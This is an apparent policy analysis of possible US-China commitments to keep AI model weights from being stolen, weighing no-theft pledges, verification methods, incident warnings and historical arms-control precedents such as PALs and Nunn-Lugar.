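*modelDNA* (2026) treats a false accusation of copying as a worse mistake than missing a copy. A developer could strengthen its case by hiding a mark in the weights, but according to *AttnDiff* (2026), a mark can reduce the model's quality and doesn't help if the thief took the file before the developer added it. The sampling method in *modelDNA* may be more useful. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights, about 1 to 2 percent of the file if each weight takes two bytes.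 A company might therefore be able to prove ownership to a neutral expert without handing over the whole model.

None of these tests works on a model that the thief never shows to anyone, such as one that an army keeps on an isolated network and uses to find software flaws. The tests could catch a company that published a disguised copy of a rival's model, which is close to the commercial theft that the 2015 agreement banned.

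### What an inspector learns

To confirm that a laboratory meets RAND's SL4, an inspector would need to see the network plan, the list of people who can reach the weights, the security hardware and the record of past failures. A thief would want the same information. Talks also yield intelligence, and Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value safety talks with Beijing for what they reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

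Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, think this problem largely explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though a deal could save both sides the cost of an arms race. They point out that inspections can remove the fear of secret cheating, which many scholars blame for the lack of deals, but that inspectors may also see things that would help their own state win a war. A deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating unprofitable (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information than keep the deal (the security requirement).

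In their model, secret cheating doesn't pay when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to cheat, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, and G is what success is worth compared with the punishment for cheating. S is the total benefit of having a deal, τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt, and δ is the discount factor. The left-hand side is the expected loss from ending the deal, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 5.5 and k = 0.1, the other side must notice at least 37 percent of attempts for the deal to hold.

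The formula assumes that successful cheating becomes public at once, because a state with a new weapon wants its rivals to know. A state that has stolen weights would rather hide the theft. If the victim notices successful thefts no more often than failed ones, the condition becomes δτS ≥ δλG − k, and the share of thefts it must notice rises to 49 percent. If the model is more valuable, with G at 8, the share rises to 74 percent.

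Cooperative monitoring of a no-theft pledge would mean letting a rival inspect an intelligence service, which no government would accept. Coe and Vaynman predict that the trade-off between checking a deal and protecting secrets is worst where the thing to be inspected sits beside many other secrets, and a spy agency is an extreme example. A no-theft pledge therefore has to be what they call a closed deal, in which each side relies on what it can see for itself. This approach has worked in some past arms talks.

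| Arms | Could rivals check from outside? | What inspections might have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, because they took years to build in the open | Inspections were unnecessary | Treaties limited them until the mid-1930s |
| Armies and aircraft in the same period | No, because civilian factories and men could switch quickly to war | Britain's low stocks of war material | No agreement |
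| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1991–2003 | No | Saddam Hussein's personal security | Iraq obstructed inspections, and the United States invaded |
| American and Soviet medium-range missiles, 1980s | No, because mobile launchers could escape satellites | Details of other missiles and factories | A treaty with limited inspections |

A weights file resembles the aircraft more than the warships, because it is easy to move and hard to tell from other data. Coe and Vaynman expect a closed deal to be harder for cyber weapons than for warships. But states can improve their own monitoring. Talks on limiting nuclear missiles failed in 1964 and succeeded later, after satellites let each superpower count the other's launchers. Similarly, a laboratory could make a no-theft pledge easier to keep by detecting intruders better, and it needs nobody's permission to do so.

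A security pledge is different because a state has less to gain by breaking it. A state that neglects its own laboratories saves some money and inconvenience, but it also risks losing its own models. Inspectors therefore need not catch every lapse, but what they learn could help their own spies steal the models. Suppose that inspectors with access x, from 0 to 1, detect a lapse with probability x, and that the pledge requires a probability of at least 0.6. Suppose also that their access raises the chance of a successful theft from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.5x, and that the laboratory's government will tolerate a chance of at most 0.3. No deal is then possible, because x would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. If a better inspection method raised the chance of theft only to 0.1 + 0.2x, any level of access from 0.6 upwards would satisfy both sides.

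Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from a few large arms races chosen for their variety. It shows that the trade-off has blocked deals, but not how often it would block them in a new field. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

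### A short list of storage sites

A laboratory could declare the few places where it keeps its weights and promise to keep them nowhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes something similar for tracking how companies use their models. Strong security would keep the weights inside a data centre, which monitors would watch closely. Visitors could count machines, install cameras and check the physical barriers without seeing the weights.

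Simple visits are the most mature option. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips at data centres immediately if governments gave them access. The visits would reveal little about a large commercial site that satellites can already see, but more about an isolated one. A saboteur could also use a list of sites to choose targets.

Inspectors who visit a laboratory cannot prove that it has no other copy, because a two-terabyte file fits on one drive. A popular model also has to run in many places to serve its customers. Declared sites therefore suit unreleased models best, but those are also the models whose existence a company most wants to hide.

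### Hardware that both sides can examine

American and Soviet negotiators solved a similar problem in the 1980s. American officials wanted to check that a Soviet missile factory no longer made a banned type, but the Soviet Union didn't want them to study the permitted missiles built there. The Americans devised a sensor for the factory exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

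A meter on a data centre's outgoing cables could do the same for weights by reporting only whether the month's total stayed under an agreed limit. If the limit were 100 gigabytes, a two-terabyte model would take at least 20 months to leave by that route, unless the thief compressed it. At about five kilobytes per answer, the same limit would allow 20 million answers a month, which is plenty for a research site but too few for a popular chatbot. The meter would reveal roughly how busy the site was, and it would not detect weights carried out on a drive.

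Scher and Thiergart discuss related hardware for a different purpose, which is to stop data centres from secretly training large models together. They suggest connecting groups of, say, 128 chips by fast links and allowing only a slow link to the outside, which they think would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a secure processor attached to an AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test. Confidential computing could let assessors run an agreed test on a model without seeing the weights, but Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a state.

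Each government would also fear that the other had hidden something in the equipment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint projects can expose secrets and give a partner the chance to plant a backdoor. They also describe how the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, dealt with this fear. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before takeoff or provide one of its own, and the aircraft could carry only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution.

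The two sides could treat a meter in the same way by building a batch together, taking some apart at random and installing the rest. A simple design would help. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because the early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. They think verification research is one of the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals.

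A meter is much closer to existing technology than sealed storage for the weights is. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

### Neutral assessors and published tests

A neutral assessor could inspect a laboratory and tell the other government only whether it had passed. The rival would get the assurance without the details, but the assessor would still know them. An assessor who visited both American and Chinese laboratories would therefore be a very attractive target for either side's spies. Iraq is a discouraging precedent. The CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations teams sent to check that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, and used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein.

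Each government could instead assess its own laboratories by a shared method and exchange the results. No foreigner would enter a laboratory, but each government would have to trust the other's report. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could expose a false report, and Scher and Thiergart consider both likely to be effective. But interviews would give a foreign service a chance to recruit employees, and staff might be afraid to speak freely.

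Neither the United States nor China is ready to check such a pledge. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no central equivalent and divides supervision among several ministries and agencies. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents to the government. The two countries also have no shared method for checking yet, and participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance.

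Published test results would require less trust if they came from teams that had tried to steal the weights. A laboratory could hire specialists to attack it and announce that they had failed, which would reveal little about its defenses. A full account of a successful attack would help the next thief, so companies would publish mainly their successful defenses. A pass would be evidence of good security only if the rival knew how skilled the team was.

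Strong tests are expensive. One $10 million test at the strength of RAND's SL4 would take two-thirds of the American agency's annual budget, and testing six laboratories would take four times that budget. There are also no standards for top-level tests. Gekker and colleagues' participants ranked developing them second among the most cost-effective projects, though Irregular, which employs some of the contributors, could profit from the recommendation.

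Days before the November summit, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the United States and China to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced AI systems. These would probably be tests of what a model can do, rather than of how well a laboratory guards it. The emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, which Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed in September, was not yet operating.

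### Security companies as witnesses

Private companies provided the best public evidence about the 2015 agreement. Porter argues that FireEye's report on the decline in Chinese intrusions helped the agreement survive, because without a clear trend a few ambiguous cases could have dominated American politics. FireEye's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, so it had good reason to think that what it saw was representative. Porter admits that it could have missed some thefts, for example from foreign subsidiaries, but doubts that theft could have continued on its earlier scale unnoticed.

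That reasoning depends on how many thefts a state carries out. Suppose each theft has a 25 percent chance of being discovered within a year. If a state carries out 20, the chance that all of them stay hidden is about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰). If it carries out one, the chance is 75 percent. An observer who starts the year believing there is a 50 percent chance of a single theft would still put the chance at 43 percent after a year without a discovery. Discovering a theft, by contrast, would be strong evidence.

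A company that monitors a laboratory's network also learns how the network works, so American and Chinese developers are unlikely to let firms from the other country do it. Each country could use its own firms, but its rival would then have to trust companies that answer to that country's government. Their reports would be more credible if they included technical evidence that outsiders could check, but hackers would also learn from that evidence how they were detected.

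Porter thinks security companies should supply information and leave formal accusations to governments, which also consider law and diplomacy. He notes that parties to arms treaties regularly accuse one another of violations without abandoning the treaties. Two governments with a pledge on weights would need the same tolerance, because they would often face suspicions that neither could prove.

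## Which commitments could both sides keep?

Of the six commitments that could help protect weights, only a no-theft pledge would require an intelligence service to stop copying them. The others would let it continue spying while the state guarded its own models, warned its rival about criminals, or kept a stolen copy locked away. Neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping its word, so a modest promise that a spying state could keep may be worth more than an ambitious one that it would probably break.

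| Commitment | What each state would promise | Could a state keep it while spying on the other's laboratories? |
|---|---|---|
| No-theft pledge | Not to steal the other's weights, or knowingly help anyone who does | Only if its spies copy no weights |
| Parallel hardening | To protect its own laboratories better, without waiting for the other | Yes |
| Sharing security methods | To tell the other how to protect weights | Partly, because it would hold back methods that stop its own spies |
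| Warning of thefts | To tell the other when a third party has stolen weights | Yes for its own losses, but rarely for thefts that its spies notice |
| Guarding obtained weights | To lock up any copy it gets and pass it to nobody | Yes, if few people use the copy |
| Joint action against thieves | To help the other find and prosecute criminals | Yes, unless the thieves work for it |

### Paying for a no-theft pledge

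A no-theft pledge would help the leader most, because its laboratories hold most of the weights worth stealing. In the payoff model, the leader loses 8 from each theft and the follower gains 3. If the leader paid the follower between 3 and 8 each round, both would be better off than with theft. But the follower could take the payment and steal anyway, so the leader has to pay enough to make cheating unattractive.

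Suppose the leader pays w in each round until it catches a theft, then stops for good, and the follower steals in every round after that. Let d be the discount factor and p the chance that the leader catches a theft before the next round. The follower keeps the pledge if

w ≥ 3 + 3(1 − d) / (d × p)

The first 3 of the payment replaces what the follower could earn by stealing in every round. The rest is a premium large enough that one secret theft isn't worth the risk of losing the payments.

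| Discount factor d | Chance of catching a theft p | Payment needed per round | Is it less than the leader's loss of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7 | Yes, just |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 11 | No |

Patient states could therefore make a deal even with poor detection, while states that expect the AI race to end soon could not. The most obvious thing the United States could offer is access to American chips. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact with China. But more chips would help China train better models, which would shrink the lead the United States wants to protect.

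Washington is moving in the opposite direction. Lin reports that under guidance of 1 December, some overseas data centres must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. A pledge signed under these conditions would give the trailing side almost nothing in return for its restraint.

A government that planned to keep stealing model weights might still sign a pledge not to, because refusing would look like an admission. The pledge would then last until someone found evidence of the theft. A government that signed in good faith would be most tempted to break the pledge if its rival built a model far better than any on sale, which is also when the rival would most need the protection.

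Some American critics oppose any firm commitment. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts continuous talks, voluntary norms and a crisis hotline, but rejects binding commitments and verifiable metrics because they could slow American companies while China failed to reciprocate. This objection is weaker against a no-theft pledge than against a limit on development, because the pledge would restrict the NSA without limiting what American companies could build.

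### Hardening laboratories in parallel

Each government could instead require better security at its own laboratories, or help pay for it, whatever the other did. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that, for now, the most important steps on AI safety will be domestic. He expects at most light coordination between the two countries.

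This commitment also favours the leader. If a security measure stops three in ten of the follower's thefts, it saves the leader 2.4 per round in the payoff model (0.3 × 8), even if the follower does nothing in return. The follower gains less because the leader has little reason to copy its models. But China has growing reasons to harden its laboratories. If the Ministry of Commerce restricts the export of some weights, it will also want to stop people from smuggling them out of the country.

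A state could keep a promise to secure its own laboratories without giving up any spying abroad. Its rival would benefit from the better protection against criminals but lose some of its own access to those laboratories. If one side failed to keep the promise, the other would not automatically stop, since a laboratory has no reason to undo its security improvements just because a foreign laboratory has made none.

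Commercial pressure is the most likely reason for the commitment to fail. A company that keeps its weights in a few places and restricts staff access will work more slowly than a less careful competitor, so companies in each country could gradually abandon voluntary measures. Governments can prevent this by applying the same rules to all their leading companies. Fear could also weaken the commitment, because a sudden move to a sealed site might look to the other side like the start of a secret project. Announcing the reasons for the move and the general security standard in advance would make that misreading less likely.

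### Sharing security methods

Sharing security methods means telling a rival how to protect weights in general, without describing any particular laboratory. Much of this advice is already public, and anyone in China can read RAND's list of attack routes or the draft SL5 standard. Government specialists could add lessons from real break-ins, such as which alarms failed and which staff habits the intruders exploited.

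The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested before the May summit that official talks could help both countries improve their testing of AI models. The countries could discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. Carnegie's researchers also wanted firm limits, with neither side explaining how it gets models to disclose sensitive data or sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Weight security would need similar limits. The countries could safely share a method for capping outgoing data, but not a diagram of the network where the cap operates.

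The side with weaker defences gains more from security advice, while the other side gains some protection from criminals. A spying state could sincerely teach measures that stop gangs but leave out those that would stop its own intelligence officers, so the recipient would wonder what was missing. In Semafor, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought an official channel on AI would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

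### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has given a rival security advice before. By the late 1950s, it kept nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, where a single American sentry sometimes guarded bombs already loaded on allied aircraft. Engineers then developed the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for weapons in Europe in June 1962.

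American officials wanted the Soviet Union to use such locks too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many people as one launched on orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks publicly at an arms control conference in Michigan. The United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs.

This worked because the Americans had no plans to use Soviet warheads, so they lost nothing if those warheads had better locks. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to prevent an unauthorised launch, so nobody needed to check that they had followed the advice. The Soviets could also build the locks in their own factories, without trusting American parts.

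The sharing stopped where it began to reveal weapon secrets. Engineers put later locks deep inside the warhead, and some versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, so explaining these locks would have meant explaining parts of the warhead. The Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for help with PALs in the 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American designs.

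The recipient may also hesitate, as Pakistan did. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons since the September 2001 attacks, but had not supplied PALs. Some American officials thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade sharing them, and Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their bombs.

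Model weights differ from warheads in that a rival's spies may want to steal weights and use them. If the United States taught Chinese laboratories to stop every intruder, it would shut out the NSA as well. Protecting weights also takes many measures, from screening staff to securing backups, so no single device can secure a laboratory the way a permissive action link (PAL) secures a bomb against unauthorized use. The nearest equivalent is a hardware cap on outgoing data. The idea is simple, each country can build its own version, and explaining it reveals nothing about how a model works.

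### Scales and fences in Russia

American help to Russia went much further than advice. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He took small amounts at a time, within the losses the plant expected in normal production, so its accounts showed nothing wrong, and police caught him by accident.

The American Congress created the Nunn–Lugar programme in 1991. From 1994, scientists from American nuclear weapons laboratories worked directly with their Russian counterparts to protect uranium and plutonium. They installed fences, radiation detectors at gates, and computer systems for tracking stocks. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work, and the two countries completed most of the planned upgrades by the end of 2008.

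Three conditions made this possible. Russia could not afford the equipment in the 1990s, and the United States paid for much of it. Both governments feared that terrorists would obtain the material. The scientists built trust by working together for years, which helped the programme survive disputes over the wars in Kosovo and Georgia.

Access was a constant difficulty because American officials wanted to see what their money had bought and Russian officials worried about what the visitors would learn. At some sites the two sides settled for photographs or written assurances instead of visits, but the plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads remained closed. By the 2010s Russia could pay for its own security and resented being a recipient of aid. It let the main agreement expire in 2013, and in late 2014, after seizing Crimea, it told the Americans it would end most of the remaining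 work.

China's AI companies do not need American money, so the United States would have much less influence over them than it had over Russian laboratories. Direct contact between engineers would also be riskier, because an American visitor to a Chinese laboratory might be looking for a way to steal its weights, and the hosts might try to recruit the visitor. American visitors to Russian uranium stores had no reason to steal the uranium. The Russian example suggests that cooperation works better when specialists meet regularly on a narrow subject, but it gives less reason to expect that China would let Americans install equipment.

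### Who could use Mythos

Defences are likely to be shared only narrowly, as the treatment of Chinese institutions in 2026 shows. In April Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), but none of them was Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

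The refusal makes sense as weight security policy. Anyone who uses Mythos to find a flaw can also exploit that flaw, so admitting a Chinese bank would have meant trusting it not to pass on what it found. But the refusal left China with no say over the security of model weights that criminals could use against its banks.

On 12 June the US government also limited foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted its controls on Fable, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

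Countries can share fixes for software flaws more easily than they can share the AI models that find the flaws. American officials could tell China about a flaw in server software that both countries' laboratories use without sharing the model that found it. They would not disclose a flaw that the NSA was using.

### What the two governments have agreed since May

The two governments have come closest to a commitment on warnings. Their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the talks to resume at Davos in January 2026.

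China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit in Beijing. The United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Bessent had spoken only of a protocol to keep models away from non-state actors. The distillation dispute continued up to the eve of the September talks (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)).

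Bessent and Chinese officials discussed AI the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating a channel for serious incidents. The White House then announced that the countries would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

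The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It was also unclear what either side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In its account of the summit, China mentioned misuse and said the two sides could continue the dialogue (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*).

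In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models and keeping humans in control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders also agreed to prepare an action plan for relations in general. Trump said both men thought minimal safeguards were good but had not discussed what "minimal" meant (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The governments had yet to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

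VOA reported that none of the written statements issued after the talks included the most specific result, the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Neither weight security nor model theft appears in Stan and Berkowitz's account of the September terms, Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting, or reports of Bessent's November speech. Bessent's May remark about non-state actors is still the closest any official statement has come to addressing either issue. In early December the most concrete new step was the American guidance on overseas computing power. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026)).

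### Warning a rival about a theft

The governments could use the incident channel to warn each other about stolen weights. If a gang stole a model from an American laboratory, the United States could tell China what the model can do, so that Chinese banks and hospitals could prepare. The warning would reveal nothing about American spying, so even a state with spies in the other's laboratories could honestly promise to send one. China would probably benefit more at first, because American companies hold most of the best unpublished models.

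The victim would still have reasons to keep quiet. A warning would embarrass the company and the government. It would also tell Chinese intelligence that a copy was loose, and Chinese officers might reach it before American police did. The victim could reduce this risk by describing the model's abilities and leaving out any clues to where the copy was.

It is harder for a state to promise to warn the other side when that side's weights are stolen, because a warning could make the state's spies lose their access. The officials who run the channel might not know about the theft unless intelligence agencies decided to tell them.

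The terms would have to be specific, or each side could decide after a theft that it did not count as an incident. For example, each government could promise to report within 48 hours if anyone outside its control obtained the weights of an unpublished model that scored above an agreed level on hacking tests. The report would state the model's abilities but need not explain how the theft happened.

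Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing arrangement based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. They argue that such talks can last if they are held regularly, kept narrow, and seen by both sides as having some value. The maritime talks have still been interrupted. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

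A gang could steal a model during such a break. Warnings would be needed most then, because each side would be quick to blame the other. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the research centre where Xiao works, warns that governments could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation. Operators could keep a purely technical line open during political quarrels, as long as neither government suspended it in protest.

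### Should the dialogue cover model theft?

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, wants the dialogue to become a "crisis management mechanism". He wants the two governments to define red lines on subjects including model theft and the use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote his proposal, think this is too much to hope for in the next phase.

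They would have government specialists meet regularly to exchange research and methods, without trading concessions. They would leave chip controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, and would not press China to restrict its open models. Red lines might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. The proposal follows the example of a 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country already favoured that policy, and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's.

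Events since May have mostly matched their expectations. The governments have agreed to talk and have mentioned exchanging test methods, and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions resembles the 2024 statement. Triolo's proposal would also force the governments to define model theft while they disagree about distillation. Triolo has himself criticised an Anthropic policy memo on similar grounds, writing that publicly presenting Chinese progress as dependent on "illicit extraction" would make technical safety talks harder.

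But Triolo's approach has an advantage if weights are stolen, because officials who had never discussed model theft would have to decide during a crisis whether to use the channel and how much to say. Defining theft narrowly, as only the copying of weight files, could avoid much of the dispute over distillation. MacCarthy and Schonander's agenda also leaves room for weight security, because it includes ways to "harden attack surfaces", or close the routes attackers can use. The specialists could therefore begin with protection and agree on a definition of theft later.

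### Guarding a copy that a spy brings home

Each state could promise to keep any foreign weights it obtained on an isolated network and never to give them to companies, contractors or allies. It would not have to admit to any theft, because the promise could cover every copy that came into its hands, including one that police found on a criminal's server. Like the 2024 statement, this could be a declaration of each country's own policy.

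The leader would gain more, because more of the stolen models would be its own. A state could keep the promise and still use a stolen model to find software flaws or study what its rival could do. The promise would also cover a case that the 2015 agreement handled badly, because an army that passed a stolen model to a company would break it, whatever the army had first intended.

One objection is that the promise would make theft safer and so more attractive. In the payoff model, a theft lowers each state's payoff by 2 because of the danger from third parties. Suppose careful storage reduces that loss to 0.5.

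| | Danger from third parties of 2 | Danger from third parties of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's gain from a theft | 3 | 4.5 |
| Leader's loss from a theft | 8 | 6.5 |

If the follower would steal anyway, the promise leaves the leader better off by 1.5 per theft. If the promise encourages more thefts, the leader still benefits as long as their number rises by less than about 23 percent (8 / 6.5 = 1.23). However, the leader would need a harsher penalty to deter theft. If it caught one theft in four, the penalty would have to exceed 18 instead of 12.

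The promise would be hardest to keep when a state wanted the full value of a stolen model. Keeping the copy on one isolated network would leave most of the army and every company without it. Officials might train a smaller model on its outputs and claim that they had not passed on the weights. The promise would therefore have to cover models trained on the copy's outputs. It would also have to ban storing the copy with contractors, since some contractors have leaked or sold intelligence secrets before.

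Two governments that will not stop spying could still reduce the danger their spying creates for everyone else by promising to keep stolen weights secure and not share them. It would be almost impossible to check whether either side was complying until a copy escaped. The promise would work mainly as an instruction to a state's own officials, who could cite it when a ministry or company asked for the weights. Even careful storage can fail, as the NSA's loss of its hacking tools showed.

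### Joint action against criminal thieves

The two countries could also help each other catch people who steal weights for money. They would trace payments, seize servers, preserve evidence and prosecute suspects. Both governments already accept cooperation of this kind. The most successful part of the 2015 agreement dealt with ordinary cybercrime, and Xinhua reports that at Shenzhen Xi praised the results of joint work against online fraud and said it could go further.

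Joint action against gangs that steal model weights would benefit the victim's country more in any one case, but either country could be the victim. It would be especially useful when a gang stole from a laboratory in one country and used servers in the other. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so each would usually have to prosecute suspects it found on its own territory, or the two would have to work through a third country.

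Police would also need to confirm that a seized file was the stolen model without asking the company to send them the original. The company could give them a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one bit is altered. A matching hash would identify an exact copy. If the thief had changed the file slightly, the hashes would not match, and investigators would need the sampling methods that compare parts of two models.

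A state that spies could still keep a commitment to help the other side pursue people who steal model weights, as long as the thieves were not working for it. If a request named a hacker who also sold secrets to a ministry, the ministry would have a strong reason to protect him. Each refusal would make the other government less willing to answer the next request. China could also object that Washington cannot separate criminals from spies, citing American indictments of Chinese officers, and the United States could suspect that Chinese requests target political opponents.

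A recovered copy could cause the worst dispute. If American police seized a server holding an unpublished Chinese model, the NSA would want to examine it before anyone deleted it. Chinese intelligence services would want the same if police there found an American model. A joint investigation would therefore need a rule for handling recovered weights. Police could verify the file's hash, keep the evidence that identified the thief, and wipe the weights within a few days while an official from the other country watched. That official could not rule out an earlier copy, so the arrangement would still depend partly on the promise to guard any weights and never pass them on.
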